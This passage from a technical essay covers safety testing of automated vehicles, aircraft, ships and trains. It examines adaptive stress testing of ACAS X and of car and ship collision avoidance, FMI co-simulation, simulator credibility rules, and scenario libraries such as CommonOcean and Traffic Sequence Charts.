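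ESA didn't choose between the explanations. In *Ariane 501* (1996), it promised to switch off the alignment function after lift-off, keep units from shutting down when they detected a fault, and test their electronics with real trajectories. Le Lann's *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5* points out that the next two flights succeeded with the function off. Their success is therefore no evidence that anyone had repaired the function's code.

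ESA also promised that equipment makers and the rocket's designers would regularly exchange information. The makers would report how their units behaved, both normally and when they failed, and the designers would tell them how each unit would be used in flight. Before the accident, the supplier knew the 16-bit limit and the rocket's designers knew the trajectory, but no one had asked either group to compare them.

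## Simulation-based failure search taken from aircraft to cars and ships

One ordinary simulated flight with a real guidance unit would have exposed the Ariane 5 fault. Other faults appear only when several unlikely events coincide, for example when two aircraft turn towards each other just as one pilot is reacting to an instruction. Engineers are unlikely to think of such a combination, and random simulation might need millions of runs to find it. Adaptive stress testing automates the search for these combinations. Its developers first applied it to aircraft collision avoidance, and researchers have since used it on cars and ships. They reused a method, so each team expected to produce new results. It is less obvious how much of the method each team had to rebuild.

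### How the search works

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for finding the most likely way for a system to fail. Likelihood matters because some failure is nearly always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve across the road at the last moment, and no driving software could avoid it. A long list of such crashes would not help a designer much.

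The search runs in a simulator that contains the system under test and a model of its surroundings. Everything random in those surroundings counts as a disturbance, including gusts of wind, sensor errors and the movements of other people. Engineers must supply a model of how probable each disturbance is. An agent then learns which disturbances to select through reinforcement learning: it tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its choices to increase that reward.

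A search runs as follows:

1. The simulator starts from a fixed situation, such as two aircraft 40 seconds apart.
2. The agent selects a disturbance. The simulator applies it, the system under test responds, and the simulated clock moves on one step.
3. The simulator reports the probability of that disturbance and whether a failure has occurred.
4. The run ends at a failure or at a time limit. If nothing failed, the simulator also reports how close the run came to a failure.
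5. The agent converts these reports into a reward and starts another run, favouring choices that have scored well.
6. After thousands of runs, the engineers take the highest-scoring one and replay it.

The reward has a different form at each stage:

- At each step before the end, it is log p(x | s), the logarithm of the probability of disturbance x in situation s.
- At the end of a run with a failure, it is a fixed amount, R, of zero or more.
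- At the end of a run without a failure, it is −d, where d is the miss distance.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total reward is the one with the most probable sequence of disturbances. The miss distance helps the agent before it has found any failure by distinguishing near misses from wide ones.

The agent does not need information about how the system works. The FAA gave Lee and colleagues its collision-avoidance software as a compiled program whose internal state they could not read. They had the agent choose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing disturbances directly. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same run, so the agent can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that led there. It uses a technique called Monte Carlo tree search, which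 keeps a branching record of the sequences tried and spends more time on promising branches while still sampling new ones.

The search method used in adaptive stress testing is easy to move between domains because it needs little from the simulator. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) list only three required functions in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*: one to reset the simulator, one to advance it by a step and one to check whether the run has ended. They also warn that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario, and those models are much harder to move.

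### A small example

Suppose a driverless shuttle is three seconds away from a pedestrian standing 2 metres from its lane. The shuttle stops in time if the pedestrian enters the lane in the first two seconds, but hits them if they enter in the third. In each second the pedestrian stands still with probability 0.9, takes a one-metre step towards the lane with probability 0.09, or dashes two metres towards it with probability 0.01. Four of the 27 possible runs show how the reward works.

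| Pedestrian's moves | Outcome | Probability | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still, still, still | Miss by 2 m | 0.729 | −0.32 |
| Still, still, step | Miss by 1 m | 0.0729 | −2.62 |
| Still, step, step | Collision | 0.0073 | −4.92 |
| Still, still, dash | Collision | 0.0081 | −4.82 |

If the reward for a collision is zero and the penalty for a miss is the distance in metres, standing still scores −2.32 and the best collision scores −4.82, so the agent would learn to leave the pedestrian on the pavement. Lee and colleagues therefore require a large enough gap between the failure reward and the miss penalty. With a penalty of 10,000 plus 1,000 per metre, standing still scores about −12,000, one late step scores about −11,000, and the dash still scores −4.82. The agent is now rewarded for moving the pedestrian closer, then for causing a collision, and finally for choosing the dash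 over the two steps.

On a street where people rarely run, the probability of a dash falls to 0.002 and that of a step rises to 0.098. The failure involving a dash then has a probability of 0.0016, against 0.0086 for the one involving two steps. The most likely failure is now a pedestrian walking into the lane, although the shuttle and its software have not changed. A failure that is most likely under the engineers' model of disturbances may not be the most likely one on another street, let alone in another domain.

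The example also shows a limit on what the search can contribute to a safety case. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer point out that once engineers know the most likely failure, they know that every other failure is at most as likely. This holds only if the search found the most likely failure, and the researchers acknowledge that it can settle on a less likely one. Even then, it limits the probability of each run separately, not of all failures combined. On the first street, the runs that end in a collision have a combined probability of 0.024, three times that of the dash. A claim about how often the shuttle will hit someone needs the combined probability, which the search does not calculate.

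### Aircraft: ACAS X and TCAS

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry a system that monitors nearby traffic and tells the pilots to climb, descend or hold their altitude when a collision is perhaps 20 to 40 seconds away. The established system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), has worked well, but studies predicted many more unnecessary alerts as air traffic increased, so the FAA developed a replacement, ACAS X. Lee and colleagues, who were part of the team that validated ACAS X, searched for failures in several prototypes.

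A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The miss distance was the distance between the aircraft at their closest point. For encounters between two aircraft, the starting positions and the pilots' intended manoeuvres came from a statistical model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had built from a large body of American radar data. The simulated pilots always complied with instructions, responding to the first after five seconds and to later ones after three. The agent controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction.

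The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. These are not accident rates, because the researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble and gave the agent 2,000 attempts at each two-aircraft encounter and 1,000 at each three-aircraft one. The search also does not show that the other 82 two-aircraft encounters were safe, since Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a collision was impossible or the agent had missed it. Ordinary random simulation found no collisions in the same computing time.

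In several of the failures, one aircraft crossed the other's altitude while its pilot was still reacting to an instruction, so it began its climb from below the other aircraft. In others, pilots first manoeuvred hard in the opposite direction to their instructions. Lee and colleagues judged such cases very rare in practice. They thought sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft were even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the warnings about nearby traffic that the real system gives pilots before it issues an instruction.

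The three-aircraft search exposed a flaw in the logic. ACAS X units coordinate in pairs, so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. With three aircraft, one may receive conflicting messages from the other two. It then normally stays level while they go around it. The agent found encounters in which all three received conflicting messages. The system instructed them all to follow the same climb rate, and they closed in on one another without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew that this could happen, and the TCAS and ACAS X teams were working on it.

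For those encounters, the researchers spaced three aircraft evenly around a circle, pointed them at the centre and drew their speeds and altitudes from fixed ranges. The result is good evidence that the flaw exists and of how it arises, but because the starting positions were not based on radar data, it is no evidence of how often three real aircraft would meet this way.

Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS by running a simulator for each system in parallel, using the same seeds. They rewarded the agent for causing a near mid-air collision in one simulator while avoiding it in the other. They searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters in each direction and kept the ten best runs from each encounter.

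| | Runs with a near mid-air collision | Encounters they came from |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 39 | 22 |

The search found 39% more failures specific to TCAS. Conventional simulation studies also favored ACAS X, which reduced the risk of a near mid-air collision by 17% to 54%, depending on the set of encounters. One of those sets contained 75 million encounters, so it is far better evidence of how much safer ACAS X is, but the 28 failures are more useful to a designer. Some occurred because ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which spares pilots unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

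The researchers reported their findings to the ACAS X development team to guide its work and help it assess the remaining risk. In September 2018 RTCA, an American body that develops aviation standards, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS. The search had examined development versions of ACAS X, so even within aviation its results applied to software that was still changing.

### Cars: a failure that may be the pedestrian's fault

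The first road version kept the structure of the search but replaced most of its content. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. They tried three starting arrangements: one pedestrian 2 metres from the middle of the car's lane, one pedestrian 4 metres from it, and two pedestrians walking towards each other from opposite sides.

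The car used a simple formula for following traffic, which the researchers had adapted to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead. The car ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb. The researchers knew this was unsafe and wanted to see whether the search would exploit it.

The agent now controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of their position and speed. The aircraft team had a large body of radar data from which to judge what pilots usually do. The car team had no comparable data, so they assumed that pedestrians' acceleration follows a bell curve centred on zero, which means the average pedestrian walks in a straight line at a steady pace. They chose the curve's width themselves, partly to make the simulated pedestrians more likely to cross. They noted that a real pedestrian's movements might depend on where the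 car is and whether the person is paying attention.

Instead of the log-probability, the reward also used a score for how far each action was from the expected one, relative to the usual spread of actions. As in the shuttle example, the penalty for a run without a collision was 10,000 plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian.

Both the original tree search and a neural network trained to choose the disturbances found collisions in all three arrangements. The neural network found collisions that were more likely to occur. It used less than 1% of the tree search's simulation steps in two arrangements and about 43% in the third, although the paper's text gives less than 1% for all three.

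In two of the arrangements, the researchers blamed the collision on the pedestrian. In one, a single pedestrian started 2 metres away, and the agent made the person turn towards the car and walk into it. That was a failure by the study's definition, but it gave the designers no reason to change the car. When the pedestrian started 4 metres away and kept walking, the car was at fault because it had not monitored the area beyond the kerb. The remedy was to widen the area it monitored.

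Defining failure was less difficult for aircraft because both carried the system under test, which was designed to keep them apart. A car shares the road with people who have no such system and can move unpredictably. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues concluded that the search should count only collisions for which the car is responsible. This requires a formal model of responsibility, which they left for later work. The model would have to reflect traffic law, so it might need to change even when the car moves to another country.

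### Ships: when the tester knows only one opponent

Ships turn and stop slowly, so a search that adjusts their motion at every moment can produce tracks no crew would steer. In an earlier maritime version of the method, the agent controlled a ship's acceleration directly, and the ship could move jerkily or steer continuously towards the vessel under test. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, instead let the agent choose waypoints, which are positions a ship steers towards in sequence. The agent could set up to five waypoints for each ship, the steering angle was limited to 30 degrees, and every new waypoint had to take the ship nearer to its destination.

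The study simulated three vessels, one running the collision-avoidance software under test and two steered by the agent. An earlier version with one hostile ship had produced only near misses, so the researchers added a second to make the test harder. They took their 100 starting situations from a traffic generator made by DNV, a Norwegian classification society that sets and checks technical standards for ships.

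The software was deliberately simple. When it predicted a collision, it cut the throttle to half and turned the ship to starboard by a fixed angle. It could respond to only one threat at a time, which the researchers knew was a weakness.

The agent could observe the positions and speeds of all three ships and some of the commands on board the vessel under test, but not that vessel's full internal state. Two situations could therefore look identical to the agent but develop differently. The researchers therefore gave the agent a recurrent policy, a neural network that carries information forward from earlier observations.

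The reward also changed. A collision or a long departure from the planned route counted as a failure, and the penalty for a miss grew with the logarithm of the final distance between the ships. Before the end of a run, the agent earned one reward for avoiding sudden changes of steering angle and another for steering towards an interception. These rewards replaced one based on the log-probability of its disturbances.

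The aircraft search looked for the most likely failures under a model fitted to radar data, whereas the ship search looks for plausible collisions with opponents that are trying to cause one. A smooth track may look realistic, but Sitorus and colleagues do not describe comparing the tracks with recorded ship traffic, and few captains steer to intercept another vessel. The ship search is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but its results should not be called "most likely failures".

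After training, the agent caused a collision in 68 of the 100 situations. Some of the remaining 32 may have been impossible, because the hostile ships were sometimes too slow or too far away to intercept. The agent had trained on the same 100 situations, so the score does not show how it would do in new ones.

The benefit of memory was small. The researchers trained each type of agent five times, and each run took most of a week. The recurrent agent, which has memory, found an average of 66.8 collisions, compared with 65.2 for a similar agent without memory and 51.8 for a third design. The agent without memory won three of the five rounds, although its results varied more.

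Sitorus and colleagues then changed only the turn direction in the collision-avoidance software, from starboard to port. The trained agent's score fell from 68 collisions to 19. They trained the agent for another 10 million steps, picking one of the two versions at random for each run, and its score against the port-turning version rose to 55.

An assessor with only the first agent could easily have concluded, wrongly, that turning to port reduced collisions by 72%. About three-quarters of that improvement disappeared after retraining, so most of it came from the agent's lack of practice against ships that turn to port. The remaining gap between 68 and 55 is also a poor measure of which is safer, because the second agent divided its new training between the two versions.

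The researchers present the result as a sign that the agent can adapt, and it did after retraining. The drop to 19 matters more for reuse, because the method carried over to the new software but the trained agent did not, even though the only change was the direction of a turn. A trained agent has learned tactics that worked against one system. If a second system survives them, it may be safer, or it may have different weaknesses.

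### What each domain had to supply

The researchers kept the same loop of simulator, agent and reward across aircraft, cars and ships, but replaced nearly everything that determined what the results meant.

| | Aircraft | Car | Ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent controls | Pilots' manoeuvres when not following an instruction | Pedestrians' acceleration and the car's sensor errors | Waypoints of two other ships |
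| What counts as likely | A statistical model fitted to radar data, for two-aircraft encounters | An assumed bell curve | Smooth steering, with no traffic model |
| Failure | Two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically | Any collision with a pedestrian | A collision involving the ship under test, or a long departure from its route |
| Miss distance | Distance at the closest point | Distance between car and nearest pedestrian at the end | Logarithm of the final distance between ships |

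The second row matters most for a safety case, and the evidence behind it grew weaker with each move. Researchers could avoid this by fitting a model of pedestrians to video recordings or a model of ships to tracking data, which would give better grounds for claiming that the search finds likely failures. But the work would have to start from observations in the new domain, because pilots' habits don't help predict when a pedestrian will step off a kerb.

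Adaptive stress testing had to be reworked even for a different task within aviation. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested software that turns a flight plan into a path for the autopilot. There was no other aircraft to avoid, and the agent chose waypoints and winds. The main failure was a discrepancy in the length of an arc in the predicted path. The software processed a whole flight plan at once, so the researchers also changed the search to give a reward only at the end of a run and to account for how severe a failure was.

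The method found more failures, and more likely ones, than random simulation did. The researchers intended it for use during development, to help engineers find faults to fix, and described tests against written requirements as the route to final certification under DO-178C. In both aviation projects, the search gave developers information they could act on, and neither team offered a regulator a low number of failures as proof that a system was safe.

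### Connecting simulators from different makers

Sitorus and colleagues simulated a ship by combining separate models of its hull, engines, rudder, autopilot and other parts, so they could switch versions of the collision-avoidance software by replacing a single file. This method, called co-simulation, runs the models together while each does its own calculations. It depends on a common format, and the one the team used came from the car industry.

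The format is the Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI). It grew out of MODELISAR, a European project that ran from 2008 to 2011 to improve the design of vehicle systems and their embedded software. The Modelica Association's *10 Years of FMI* (2018) records that the carmaker Daimler started the project, which cost €26 million. Carmakers had no standard way to connect simulation models from their many parts suppliers, who use different simulation tools and do not want to reveal how their products work.

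Under the standard, a supplier packs a model into a Functional Mock-up Unit (FMU). The Modelica Association's *Functional Mock-up Interface Specification* defines an FMU as a ZIP file whose essential parts are a description of every variable the model exposes and the code that runs the model. The supplier can provide the code in compiled form to keep the model's workings private.

In co-simulation, a coordinating program connects the units:

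1. It gives each unit its current inputs. The rudder unit, for instance, receives the commanded rudder angle.
2. It tells each unit to advance by a set interval. The units do their own calculations and exchange nothing in the meantime.
3. It collects their outputs, such as the force on the rudder, and passes them on as inputs to other units.
4. It repeats the cycle until the simulation ends.

More than 230 tools now support the standard, and its use has spread well beyond cars. The Modelica Association lists Boeing, Airbus, DNV and the railway supplier Knorr-Bremse among the organisations that contribute to it or advise on it. The Modelica Association's *FMI 3.0* (2022) added features intended for uses such as autonomous driving and virtual versions of a vehicle's electronic control units.

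FMI is a successful case of reuse across domains, but the domains share only a format. The specification sets out design principles for the interface and leaves the content of the units to their makers. A rudder model can fully meet the standard and still calculate the wrong force in shallow water, perhaps because its maker compared it only with a ship in deep water.

Units that are each correct can also give wrong results when combined. Suppose two ships approach each other head-on at 6 knots each, so the gap closes by about 6 metres every second. If the units exchange data once a second, the collision-avoidance software uses a position that is off by at most about 6 metres, but if they exchange data every ten seconds, the error can reach about 60 metres. A ship might therefore avoid a collision in one simulation but not in the other, even though both use the same files.

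Suppliers are willing to share their models as compiled FMUs because the design details stay hidden, but this also hides them from an assessor. The engineers who mapped railway evidence to aviation rules insisted on having such details for the computer they wanted to reuse. With a compiled FMU, an assessor can still compare the outputs with measurements from a real ship, but cannot examine the code for assumptions that the measurements did not test.

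### When a simulator is good enough

Simulation credibility is the justified trust that a simulator's results match reality closely enough for a particular use. The ACAS X simulator shows why the use matters. Its sensors made no errors, its pilots always complied eventually, and it left out the early traffic warnings. It still revealed that three aircraft could all receive conflicting messages, because that flaw lay in the coordination logic. However, it would be a poor basis for predicting how many near mid-air collisions will occur each year, since that number depends on how real pilots and sensors perform.

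The Ariane 5 flight simulations had a similar limit. They used software models in place of the guidance units, so they could show how the rocket would respond to correct guidance data, but not whether the units' own code would fail.

Current guidance in all three industries follows this reasoning. For road vehicles, the European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles, number 2022/1426, sets out five things to assess in a simulation:

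- what it can represent, and the risks of relying on it
- how accurately it reproduces real measurements
- whether its data and algorithms are sound
- what training and experience its users need
- whether it suits the assessment of this driving system in its operational design domain

A manufacturer that adds night driving to the operational design domain must recheck the simulator, even if its code hasn't changed. A camera model that matched real images at noon may reproduce headlights on a wet road very poorly.

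For ships, DNV's recommended practice *Assurance of simulation models* likewise makes the assurance a model needs depend on its intended use. A hull model that predicts fuel consumption to within a few per cent may be good enough for planning voyages but useless for testing collision avoidance if it has never been compared with a real ship's behaviour in a hard turn.

Aviation has the longest experience of approving simulators, mostly for training pilots. Under Part 60 of the US aviation regulations, the FAA compares a full flight simulator with data from the aircraft it represents and requires them to match within set tolerances. It then qualifies the simulator at one of four levels, A to D, which determine what training and testing pilots may do in it. Even Level D, the highest, doesn't make a simulator suitable for stress-testing collision-avoidance software, because much depends on what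 the other aircraft do.

An assessor of the ship study's simulator would need at least two kinds of measurement. Trials with a real vessel could show whether the models of the hull, engines and rudder respond correctly, and a supplier might deliver those results with the FMU. To check the behaviour of the other ships in the simulation, the assessor would need traffic recorded in the waters where the vessel will sail. The supplier of a rudder model cannot provide that, and recordings from one busy strait may be of little use for another.

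## Road-traffic scenario libraries rebuilt for ships and trains

Adaptive stress testing has to be given a starting situation. Car developers keep such situations in scenario libraries, which they began building when they realised they could not drive far enough to prove a car safe. Researchers working on ships and trains have since borrowed the libraries' file formats, notation and tools.

### Why developers stopped counting miles

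The simplest way to test a self-driving car is to drive it a long way and count the accidents. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash in every 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its car is at least as safe, a company would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would need almost 14 years, and the company might have to start again if it changed the software.

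Most test miles would be uneventful, so in scenario-based testing, engineers divide the conditions a vehicle may meet into types of scenario and concentrate on the risky ones. Ship researchers had even more reason to do this. Austel, Steidel and Westphal point out in *Formal Specification of Traffic Scenarios in Scenario-based Testing of Maritime Assistance Systems* that a ship can travel a long way without another vessel in sight, so a long, clean record may contain none of the rare situations that matter.

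Railway engineers turned to scenarios for a different reason. They traditionally check every possible state of a closed system, or run a standard catalogue of tests. That is enough for a driverless metro on isolated track, but a driverless train on an ordinary line must also detect people, cars and fallen trees, and nobody can list every form these might take. Wild, Becker and colleagues wrote in *A Scenario-Based Simulation Framework for Testing of Highly Automated Railway Systems* that they knew of only one driverless train running in such open surroundings, the AutoHaul system.

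A car in ordinary driving meets situations as often as they occur, so engineers can estimate its accident rate from the number of failures. A scenario library doesn't preserve those frequencies, so engineers who want an accident rate from scenario tests also need the operational profile of the place where the car will run, which describes how often each situation occurs there.

### From CommonRoad to CommonOcean

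Motion planning software works out a vehicle's path and speed. Researchers who published new planners used to find it hard to compare them, because a full description of one experiment could take several pages. Althoff, Koschi and Manzinger, in *CommonRoad*, therefore gave every experiment a short identifier:

B = M:C:S

Each benchmark combines a vehicle model (M), a cost function (C) that scores the planned movement, and a scenario (S) with a starting point and a goal. In PM2:JB1:OV001, for example, the vehicle model PM2 treats a BMW 320i as a single moving point. The planner has to reach the goal at the lowest cost without hitting anything or breaking the scenario's constraints. Anyone can change one of the three parts and keep the other two.

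Krasowski and Althoff's *CommonOcean* keeps this format for ships, partly so that researchers can adapt planners written for cars, but changes a good deal of what underlies it.

| Part | CommonRoad | CommonOcean |
|---|---|---|
| Costs kept | Time, acceleration, jerk, yaw rate and others | The same formulas |
| Cost dropped | Distance from the centre of the lane | None, because open water has no lanes |
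| Costs adapted | Steering angle and how fast it changes | Rudder angle and how fast it changes |
| Costs added | | Breaking collision rules; dangerous closeness to other ships |
| Vehicle models | From a moving point to a car with 29 state variables | From a moving point to a ship model with 20 or more parameters |
| Surroundings | A flat road surface | Water areas, with depths |
| Scenarios | Recorded road traffic and hand-made dangerous situations | Encounters extracted from ship tracking data |

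Most of the cost terms carried over because they describe movement in general. The total cost is a weighted sum, J = Σ wᵢJᵢ, and the acceleration term is the squared acceleration summed over the journey for both cars and ships. But sharing a formula doesn't make the scores comparable, since an acceleration of 1 m/s² is gentle for a car and far beyond what a loaded container ship can achieve.

The new rule term is 0 if the ship obeys all six rules that the researchers had formalised from the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, and 1 if it breaks any of them. Signs also had to be modelled differently, because a buoy is an obstacle, unlike a sign beside a road. A buoy swings on its mooring, so the scenario has to block off the whole area it can reach.

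None of the road scenarios was useful for ships, so Krasowski and Althoff wrote software to extract new ones from Automatic Identification System (AIS) data, which includes the position and course that ships broadcast by radio. All passenger ships and commercial ships above 300 gross tonnage must carry AIS. The software searches the data for a stretch of sea to find ships that came within a chosen distance of each other for a chosen time. It then deletes one of these ships and gives its starting point and destination to the planner.

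In their example, three ships met off the US coast on 29 January 2019. The researchers removed one and used a planner to route a container ship to the same destination, arriving between 38.3 and 45 minutes after the start. They gave time a weight of 0.1, acceleration 0.5 and rule-breaking 200. The planned journey took 39.5 minutes and had a weighted total of 237.097.

The journey's 2,370 seconds contribute 237.0 of the 237.097 points, and acceleration contributes the other 0.097. The ship broke none of the six rules. Breaking one would have added 200 points, while arriving at the earliest permitted moment would have saved only about 7, so breaking a rule to arrive sooner would have raised the total. But 200 points correspond to only 33 minutes of travel. In a longer scenario where breaking a rule saved more time than that, the same cost function would favor breaking it. Anyone who reuses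 the weights therefore has to check them against the new scenario.

The score is also a poor guide to how a real ship would behave. The planner used the simplest vessel model, a point that can instantly move sideways, which a ship under way cannot do. The other two ships follow their recorded tracks whatever the planner does, although their crews may have been responding to the ship that the researchers deleted. These simplifications are reasonable for comparing planners, which is the benchmark's purpose. The collection has since grown to more than 1,500 public scenarios, according to the Technical University of Munich's *CommonOcean* project page.

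### Drawing a scenario

A library also needs a way to describe a whole class of situations, such as every case of one ship overtaking another. *Using Traffic Sequence Charts for the Development of HAVs* (Damm, Kemper and colleagues, 2018) proposed a visual language for doing this when specifying and acceptance-testing highly automated vehicles. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) later extended it to ships and trains.

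A Traffic Sequence Chart shows traffic as a series of frames in time order, like a comic strip. Each frame is a sketch from above, with arrows marking the permitted distances and angles and labels giving the permitted speeds. Software turns each frame into a formula, so a computer can check whether recorded positions and speeds match the drawing.

This precision helps even in simple trials. Austel and her co-authors worked with a developer who wanted to test an object detector on an object "a few meters" away, "slightly towards the port side" of a slow-moving ship. After interviewing the test engineer, they drew a frame with the object 10 to 15 metres away, measured from centre to centre, and 0 to 10 degrees to port, with the ship moving at 1.5 to 2 knots. The crew could follow the drawing during the trial, and the software could check afterwards whether they had done so.

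Hake, Austel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assessment of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, built a complete test process around the charts. In their example, a ship overtakes an automated ship of similar size, about 40 metres long. In the basic chart, the automated ship travels at 3 to 6 knots, and the other approaches from behind at 8 to 11 knots, starting at least 700 metres away.

### Finding the dangerous version

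The basic chart describes an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre, and most of those are harmless. To find dangerous variants, Hake and colleagues adapted a hazard analysis that other researchers had developed for cars. It works from both ends:

1. Experts take something the ship might need to do, such as changing course to avoid a collision, and combine it with keywords such as "no", "less" and "too early". "Less" gives a course change that is too small.
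2. They apply the same keywords to each part of the ship. "Less" applied to the rudder gives a rudder that doesn't turn far enough, which could cause the course change in step 1 to fall short.
3. They draw a fault tree that includes conditions in the environment, to find combinations of faults and conditions that lead to a collision.

One of these combinations begins with a current from behind the ship. A rudder works by deflecting the water that flows past it, so its force depends on the ship's speed through the water. A ship making 5 knots over the ground with a 2-knot current behind it moves through the water at only 3 knots. If the force on the rudder grows with the square of this speed, and the propeller's wash is ignored, the rudder has 36% of the force that an autopilot that doesn't account for the current would calculate. The autopilot plans a turn that the ship cannot make, and the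 overtaking ship hits it.

Cars have no equivalent of this hazard. The keywords and fault trees came from road research, but the analysts identified the current only because they understood ships.

The researchers then removed the faults inside the ship and kept the conditions outside it to get an abstract scenario that any ship of this type could face. The automated ship moves at 5 knots with the current behind it. The other ship approaches at 10 knots, on course to collide with it in six minutes. The other ship begins to turn away, but not far enough, so the automated ship has to act.

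### Generating and judging the tests

A simulator needs exact positions, so Hake and colleagues next had to turn the chart into concrete scenarios. Road developers often build scenarios by stringing together ready-made manoeuvres, such as a lane change followed by braking, and varying their settings. The charts specify relations between vehicles instead of manoeuvres, so the team used a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of mathematical conditions.

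The solver describes each ship's track as a chain of smooth curves. A few control points determine each curve, which always stays inside the polygon they form. If the control points satisfy a condition in the chart, so does every position on the curve. The researchers could therefore divide the six-minute scenario into 18 steps of 20 seconds without the risk that a ship would break a condition between steps. To get another test, they tell the solver to exclude the solution it has already found. They then delete the automated ship's track and let the ship's own software steer.

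The solver uses a model of movement taken from cars, in which a vehicle always points along its path at one fixed reference point. For a car, this point lies on the rear axle. For a ship, the researchers used the pivot point it turns around and assumed that this point stays in the same place. They acknowledge that this may not hold in every scenario, and that wind and current can make a ship point one way and travel another. The tests of a ship in a current therefore start from tracks calculated without one. Hake and colleagues consider this acceptable because the simulator reproduces the ship's movement more fully, and a monitor can reject any run that departs from the chart.

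The same kind of monitor judges whether the automated ship passed. A second chart sets out what it has to do:

1. Keep its speed and course roughly steady until the other ship is 400 to 500 metres away.
2. Speed up or turn right if necessary.
3. Get at least 100 metres clear of the other ship's projected course before the two are 200 metres apart.
4. Keep that clearance until the other ship has passed.

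During the run, the monitor reports whether the ship has satisfied the requirement, has violated it or could still do either. The researchers tested it on two simulated runs. In the first, the automated ship turned away, ran roughly parallel to the other ship at a distance of more than 160 metres, and passed. In the second, it turned away correctly but headed back to its original route too early, and the monitor reported a violation as soon as clearance fell below 100 metres.

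The two runs show that the monitor can distinguish good behaviour from bad. They provide little evidence about the safety of any particular ship, because the researchers chose the behaviours to demonstrate the tool. The limits of 100, 200 and 400 metres also depend on the ship's size and turning circle, so a much larger ship would need different limits.

### Why a ship's past matters

Collision rules at sea make ship scenarios harder to store than road scenarios. Under Rule 7 of the COLREGs, a crew must assume a risk of collision if the compass bearing of an approaching ship does not appreciably change.

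Suppose ship A is heading north and ship B is heading west, both at 10 knots, on crossing paths. If each is 2 nautical miles from the crossing point, B is 45 degrees to the right of A's bow. Six minutes later each has 1 mile to go, and the bearing is still 45 degrees. They will collide after another six minutes. If B starts 3 miles away instead, the bearing begins at 56 degrees and widens to 63 after six minutes, and B passes safely behind A.

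A computer that knows both ships' speeds and courses could predict these outcomes from a single moment. Rule 13 is a more basic problem because applying it can require knowing how the ships approached each other: an overtaking ship remains an overtaking ship even if the bearing later changes. When B is close on A's right-hand side and their courses converge, B must keep clear if it came up from behind, but A must keep clear if B arrived from the side. The ships' positions and speeds may be identical in both cases.

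A recording that begins halfway through the encounter therefore cannot show which ship is at fault. On the road, lanes, signs and traffic lights usually show who has priority at any given moment, though some rules also depend on what happened earlier. At an American four-way stop, for example, the first car to arrive goes first. Hake and colleagues conclude that an automated ship has to be tested on whole traffic sequences, which a chart with several frames can describe.

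A tester also has to turn the rules into numbers. Austel, Wetzig and Westphal (2026), in *Formal specification of COLREG steering and sailing rules*, note that the rules are informal and leave room for expert interpretation because they were written for experienced crews. Rule 10, for example, tells a ship joining a traffic lane from the side to do so at as small an angle as practicable. To check this with a monitor, a tester must choose a limit in degrees, and that choice partly determines what the rule requires. The paper's formal versions cover powered ships on the open sea, but not yet narrow channels or harbours.

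### The same charts at a level crossing

Most languages for describing road scenarios rely on a fixed list of driving manoeuvres. A train cannot change lanes or swerve, so such a list is of little use to railway engineers. Because Traffic Sequence Charts have no built-in manoeuvres, Wild and colleagues could use them to describe a train approaching a level crossing without barriers.

German operating instructions require the driver to stop before the crossing and sound the horn, enter slowly if the crossing is free, and clear it quickly once the front of the train reaches the middle of the road. In the test, a car blocks the crossing while the train is 30 to 70 metres away, and stays there for 15 seconds.

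The notation carried over easily, but the method of running the tests did not. The earlier road version played back the movements of all the other vehicles on a fixed timetable. A train's mass and braking system make its arrival time hard to predict, so the car might drive off before a late train came near, and the test would check nothing.

Because a train cannot leave its track, it can differ from the planned scenario only in its timing. Wild and colleagues therefore have the software slow the scenario's clock when the train runs late, so that the car arrives later too. This adjustment has to stop before the critical moment. Otherwise, if the train failed to brake, the software might change the car's timing and prevent an accident that the train's braking should have prevented.

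The researchers adapted OpenRails, an open-source train simulator that began as a game. In a trial run, the train and car stayed within about 12 centimetres of where the scenario required them to be, and the train stopped as it should. The researchers judged the train's behaviour by watching the simulated camera picture, and planned to use automatic monitors later. They write that the setup would have to be qualified as a tool under EN 50128, the railway software standard that the Thales engineers had also started from, before it could be used for certification.

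### What the shared notation leaves out

*How Far can We Go?* (Rakow, Becker and colleagues, 2025) expresses traffic rules from road, sea and rail in the same charts and discusses both general and domain-specific limitations. In the ship and train projects, the main limits appeared once the researchers had to run the scenarios they had drawn. The ship project needed a better account of wind and current. In the railway project, engineers had to set by hand how closely each phase of a test should follow the plan, which required a deep understanding of both the scenario and the software. Wild and colleagues left open whether their clock method would work with steered vehicles, which can depart from a plan in more ways than a train can.

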